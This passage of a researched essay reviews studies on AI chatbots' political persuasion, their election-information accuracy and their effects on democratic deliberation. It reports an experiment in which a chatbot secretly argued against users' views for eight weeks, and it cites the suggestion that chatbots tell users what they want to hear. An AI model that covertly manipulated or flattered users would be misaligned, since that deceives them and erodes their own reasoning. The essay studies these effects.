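The same study tested whether AI could get people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers worked for a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, participants who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21 pence more.

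Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that chatbots can also get people to sign petitions. But the chatbots that changed people's opinions most were not necessarily the best at getting them to act, and conversations full of facts were less effective at prompting action. A ten-point change in someone's opinion of a tax is therefore weak evidence of whether they will vote differently or vote at all.

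### How long the effect lasts

After a month, about a third of the effect remained in the 2025 *Nature* study, and between 36% and 42% in the 2025 British one. The study that tested debaters contacted its participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

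A conversation in January would therefore have little effect left by a November election, but one in the last week of a campaign might keep much of its effect. Nobody has yet shown whether a second or third conversation would restore the effect or add to it. The 1.9 points that lasted are still evidence that some of the change was real, because people who had only told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear would have had little reason to repeat it months later.

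### The problem of getting attention

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to someone, and most were paid. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks this explains most of the gap between the experiments and real politics. In his September 2026 article, he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says getting someone's attention is difficult and thinks changing a view they already hold is harder still.

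Simon gives more reasons in an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He argues that people distrust political messages in general, that a chatbot's message competes with everything else on their screens, and that people find reasons to dismiss information they dislike. He expects them to treat chatbots as they already treat the politicians and newspapers they distrust.

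Some evidence supports this last prediction. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when it tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased. But labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

Simon's argument is stronger about attention than about settled views. In the British experiments, people who disagreed at the start moved more than the average participant, partly because their views had more room to change. The small shifts among American voters support him better, since they concerned a choice that most people had already made.

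Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 voters with AI instead of 10,000. That advantage is real, but it is much smaller than the price of running a chatbot suggests, because the estimates include the cost of reaching people who will listen.

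### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A chatbot does not need to attract people's attention if they already use it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the 2025 experiments probably underestimate the effect of AI, because in real life people are exposed to it continuously and may trust it more when it is part of a product they know.

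Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

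Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot cannot force its users to have such a conversation.

This is the best evidence so far about hidden influence, the kind Coeckelbergh objects to. The effect may have been small because people who use chatbots for recipes and homework seldom mentioned the policy, so most of them heard few arguments, and not because the chatbot argued badly. The same would happen with a real product that waited for its users to bring up politics. A company that had its chatbot raise the subject could get a larger effect, but users would also be more likely to notice.

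### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns gained very little from AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. They spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily.

However, we can learn little about the experiments from the advertisements. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but viewers still cannot argue with them. In the British study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than written messages from the same models.

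Text messages are a closer match. Tadepalli takes his figures from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a report on campaigns that used chatbots to text voters. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the people targeted replied. If each of them moved four points, about as far as the likely Trump voters in the *Nature* study, and nobody else moved, the average shift across everyone texted would be about 0.07 points (0.017 × 4). Even a 15.9-point shift among those who replied would produce an average of only 0.27 points. With four-point shifts, the campaign would need replies from a quarter of the people it texted to reach an average of one point.

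The calculation is rough, because people who answer a campaign's texts are unlikely to be typical voters, and many may already support the candidate. It also doesn't show that texting is a waste of money. If a campaign texts a million people, 17,000 will reply, and human canvassers would need about 4,000 hours to talk with each of them for 14 minutes. In the real campaign, between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli treats that as a weak result, but an hour is several times longer than the typical conversation in the experiments.

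Foreign governments have had trouble finding an audience too. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and clumsy ones may be easier to detect.

These cases support Simon's view that attention is the main obstacle today, but they don't show that it will remain so. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive skills in their own right. The debating experiments measured neither. If AI became good at them, the 1.7% figure might rise.

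### Why election results settle little

In his most ambitious argument, Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans, who spent the most on AI, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

But polls miss for many other reasons, such as who agrees to answer and who turns out to vote. An effect of 0.07 points, or even a whole point, would be undetectable within a four-point error. A poll also reflects any persuasion that happened before it was taken, so only a later change could show up as a miss. And nobody knows whether Republicans would have lost by more without the advertisements.

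The same problems would have applied if Republicans had beaten their polls. Commentators might then have credited AI with a victory it had nothing to do with, much as some credited Cambridge Analytica in 2016.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude from the 2024 elections that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Election results can support that conclusion, because a shift of ten percent of voters would be hard to miss, but they cannot rule out an effect of half a percent. To detect an effect that small, a campaign would have to text only a random half of its list and survey both halves after the vote.

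## Would small effects answer the warnings?

Election results and point shifts measure people's final positions, but much of the warning is about how people reach them. Suppose two residents of the town that may close its main street ask a chatbot about the plan. Ana opposes the closure until the chatbot mentions that the bus detour adds only two minutes. She checks the timetable, thinks it over and moves 30 points toward closing the street. Ben's support for the closure doesn't change, but he now believes an invented pollution figure and no longer understands why the shopkeepers object. An experiment measuring point shifts would record a large effect on Ana and none on Ben, even though Ana deliberated well and Ben is now less prepared to deliberate than he was before.

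Small shifts on an opinion scale count against the claim that AI changes how people vote. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it worsens how people form their views, which Coeckelbergh makes when he writes about epistemic agency, because the scale measures a person's verdict on an issue but not the beliefs and reasons behind it. Small shifts still set some limit on the harm, since a chatbot that seldom changes anyone's mind cannot be the source of many of the opinions people vote on.

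To test the process, researchers would have to look at what people can do after a conversation. They could check whether participants can trace a claim to its source, ask them for the best objection to their own view, or reveal that one of the chatbot's claims was false and see whether their views move back. The researchers would also need a fair comparison group, such as people who spent the same ten minutes reading a newspaper or talking to a neighbour.

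### Can AI persuasion serve deliberation?

There is a good argument that AI persuasion can support democratic deliberation. In the British experiments, chatbots persuaded people most when they supplied facts and evidence. People can check a fact or answer an argument more easily than they can a slogan or a flattering photograph. Chatbots can also explain a tax bill patiently at any hour, and few voters know a person who will do that.

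But few people could check claims as fast as those chatbots produced them, and the more persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate. A listener who accepts 30 claims without checking them is trusting the speaker. She may trust her doctor in the same way, but a doctor who misleads patients can lose their licence.

A company could slow its chatbot down, though, to leave more time for checking. The slowed-down AI still matched the coached debaters, so such a chatbot could remain persuasive.

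### Comparing chatbots with citizens' assemblies

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) looked for a standard that would separate good influence from bad without requiring agreement on which opinions are right. They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their answers shows roughly how public opinion might shift if people had the time and information to consider the issues.

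The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, without instructing the models to persuade. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of the proposals with their chatbot, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

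About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. If there were no link, a match this close would occur about 2% of the time on the political questions and 1% on questions about how chatbots should behave. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern.

Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but talking to a chatbot did not narrow it at all. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, though they did not test this. A citizen in a deliberative poll also has to face someone her preferred policy will hurt, and a chatbot cannot replace that person.

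The result is encouraging, but it mostly concerns outcomes, and the researchers accept that chatbots may change minds by a different route from deliberation. They also accept that even the polls depend on experts' choices about what to put in the briefing. They left out immigration and other subjects where the facts had changed since the polls, and 34 of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots themselves. The study also does not cover a chatbot that a campaign has told to win votes. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), whom the researchers cite, provide more direct evidence about process, finding that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

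### What happens when people are on their guard

If people resist a speaker they have reason to distrust, AI persuasion may be less dangerous than the experiments imply. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested for this resistance in 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each talked briefly with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

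Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version added true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign and saw him beside Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats learned that he had donated to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw him beside Trump. This version cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 40%. Among participants who read no warning, 34.4% gave up their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest version.

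Citizens can therefore resist persuasion, but their resistance depends on whose side the speaker seems to be on rather than on whether what it says is true. The chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the warning helped people keep them. Telling users that AI systems may be biased and should not be treated as a final authority had no detectable effect on persuasion, though this message was more even-handed and is probably what a responsible teacher would advise.

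Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. Although this looks a little like deliberation, DiGiuseppe and Robison think it fits better with people defending their party. Nearly three quarters of the effect remained despite the warning, and a campaign could avoid provoking this defence by hiding whom its chatbot works for.

### When voters ask first

Campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot, but some voters start the conversation themselves. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people, which found that 8% of American adults, or more than 20 million, were using chatbots for election information in mid-October 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 21% said they had used AI, or planned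 to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The 21% includes people who only planned to use AI, and "AI" covers more than chatbots.

Both surveys may miss people who read an AI answer without looking for one. About 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

Most people who consult a chatbot about an election want facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of such users surveyed looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe similar evidence from logs of real conversations. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5% and 18% of the queries in his data were political, and that factual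 questions far outnumbered requests for a judgement.

Still, 40% of the Pew group asked for suggestions on choosing whom to vote for. That is about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people. Britain may be similar. A survey cited in CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* found that 4.5% of respondents had used chatbots to help decide their vote, and 14.1% were open to doing so.

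The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude gave her links to voter guides and recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over City Council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced. Taylor kept a good deal of control because she set the goal herself and had sources to check. But the advice depended on a guess about how other people would vote, which no voter guide could confirm.

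### How accurate are the answers?

Published error rates range from 0% to 36%, largely because auditors count different things. States United, a group that works on election administration, found factual errors in 7% to 8% of answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in autumn 2025, and none in early 2026. But in the 2026 round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 89% of its answers about races for governor, and getting the other names right does little to help a voter who never sees the missing ones.

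De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten states. It rated 29% of the English answers incomplete, outdated or wrong, though only 12% were outdated or wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher error rate from a study by Forum AI, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. Forum AI failed 90% of the answers, but it also marked them down for bias and choice of sources.

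The results also depend on which places and models are tested. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately picked states with new rules, lawsuits or past disputes, where a model is most likely to be out of date. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time and twice got the date of Election Day wrong. Across all the models, the share of good answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once, although a model's answers to the same question can vary.

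Most auditors also reach the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the public products. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports a test in which 14% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the test used a developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the public website.

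Audits of chatbots' answers about voting procedure roughly agree once we allow for these differences. A Princeton audit that Bode and Groome describe found most answers accurate 92% to 95% of the time. An error rate of 5% to 14% is serious when a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, which depends on what chatbots say about candidates and issues.

On these subjects, chatbots seem to handle old falsehoods well and new ones badly. None of the six models in the ten-state audit endorsed a familiar false claim about elections more than 4% of the time. But in October 2026 a Russia-linked group posted a fake video accusing James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI summaries were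 still repeating the false accusation almost a day later. Journalists had not yet published enough to contradict it.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, found a similar weakness under controlled conditions. They used Coeckelbergh's idea of epistemic agency to judge whether three models reported German and Dutch parties' positions faithfully, neutrally and with the right degree of confidence. In the German test, the models scored 97% on average when the evidence was clear and 80% when it was contradictory. The study comes closer to testing process than measuring a point shift does, but it examines only the models' answers, not how citizens interpret them.

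### Many voters, few models

Suppose a thousand voters each ask a different friend about a ballot measure. The friends will err in different directions, so many of their mistakes will cancel out. If the voters all ask the same chatbot instead, they may all get the same mistake. A study of single conversations can measure how far that mistake moves each voter, but it cannot show that the group has lost the disagreement that might have exposed it.

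Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much, because Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how the six models they tested influenced opinion. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that one company is pushing its own politics, but the models could still share a slant. If that slant tipped one in fifty of the eight million people who ask for help choosing, and all of them voted, about 160,000 votes would move the same way. Those votes would seldom change a winner if they were spread across hundreds of races.

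The same experiment provides some evidence against the fear that everyone will come to think alike. Participants' opinions spread out slightly after they talked to a chatbot, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The conversations lasted ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show what years of use would do.

A company can also change overnight what millions of people read. In February 2026, while States United was collecting data, Google began replacing its written answers to many election questions with lists of links. The share of answers that mentioned a state's official election site fell from 56% to zero. But the lists offered more than twice as many sources and left users to compare them, which arguably restored some of the control that Coeckelbergh wants to protect. Voters had no say in the change. To catch such shifts, researchers would need to ask the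 public products the same questions every week and publish the answers.

### Does the alarm do harm?

Sceptics such as Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that alarm about AI can itself lower trust in elections and the news, and distract from older threats such as lying politicians and obstacles to voting. They can point out that people seem to encounter little AI-generated material. In a study of WhatsApp in India, AI had generated only about 1.1% of the images examined. Someone who had heard that fakes were everywhere might wrongly doubt many of the other images.

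The study counted images, not text or private conversations, so it is a good answer to predictions of a flood of deepfakes but a poor one to Coeckelbergh's worry about chatbots or Kreps and Kriner's about letters. Schneier and Sanders can also deny that they distract from older threats, since limits on campaign contributions and disclosure of lobbying money would be worth having even without AI.

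The charge about trust is harder to dismiss. In the bias experiment, the strongest warning slightly reduced people's general trust in chatbots and made them less willing to let one challenge their opinions again. This is not evidence about trust in elections, and some distrust of chatbots is healthy when perhaps one in ten of their answers about voting is wrong. But a warning only about a chatbot's political bias can make people hold on to mistaken beliefs. Scholars who warn about AI persuasion would do better to tell voters which answers tend to be wrong, such as those about very recent scandals, and where to check them.
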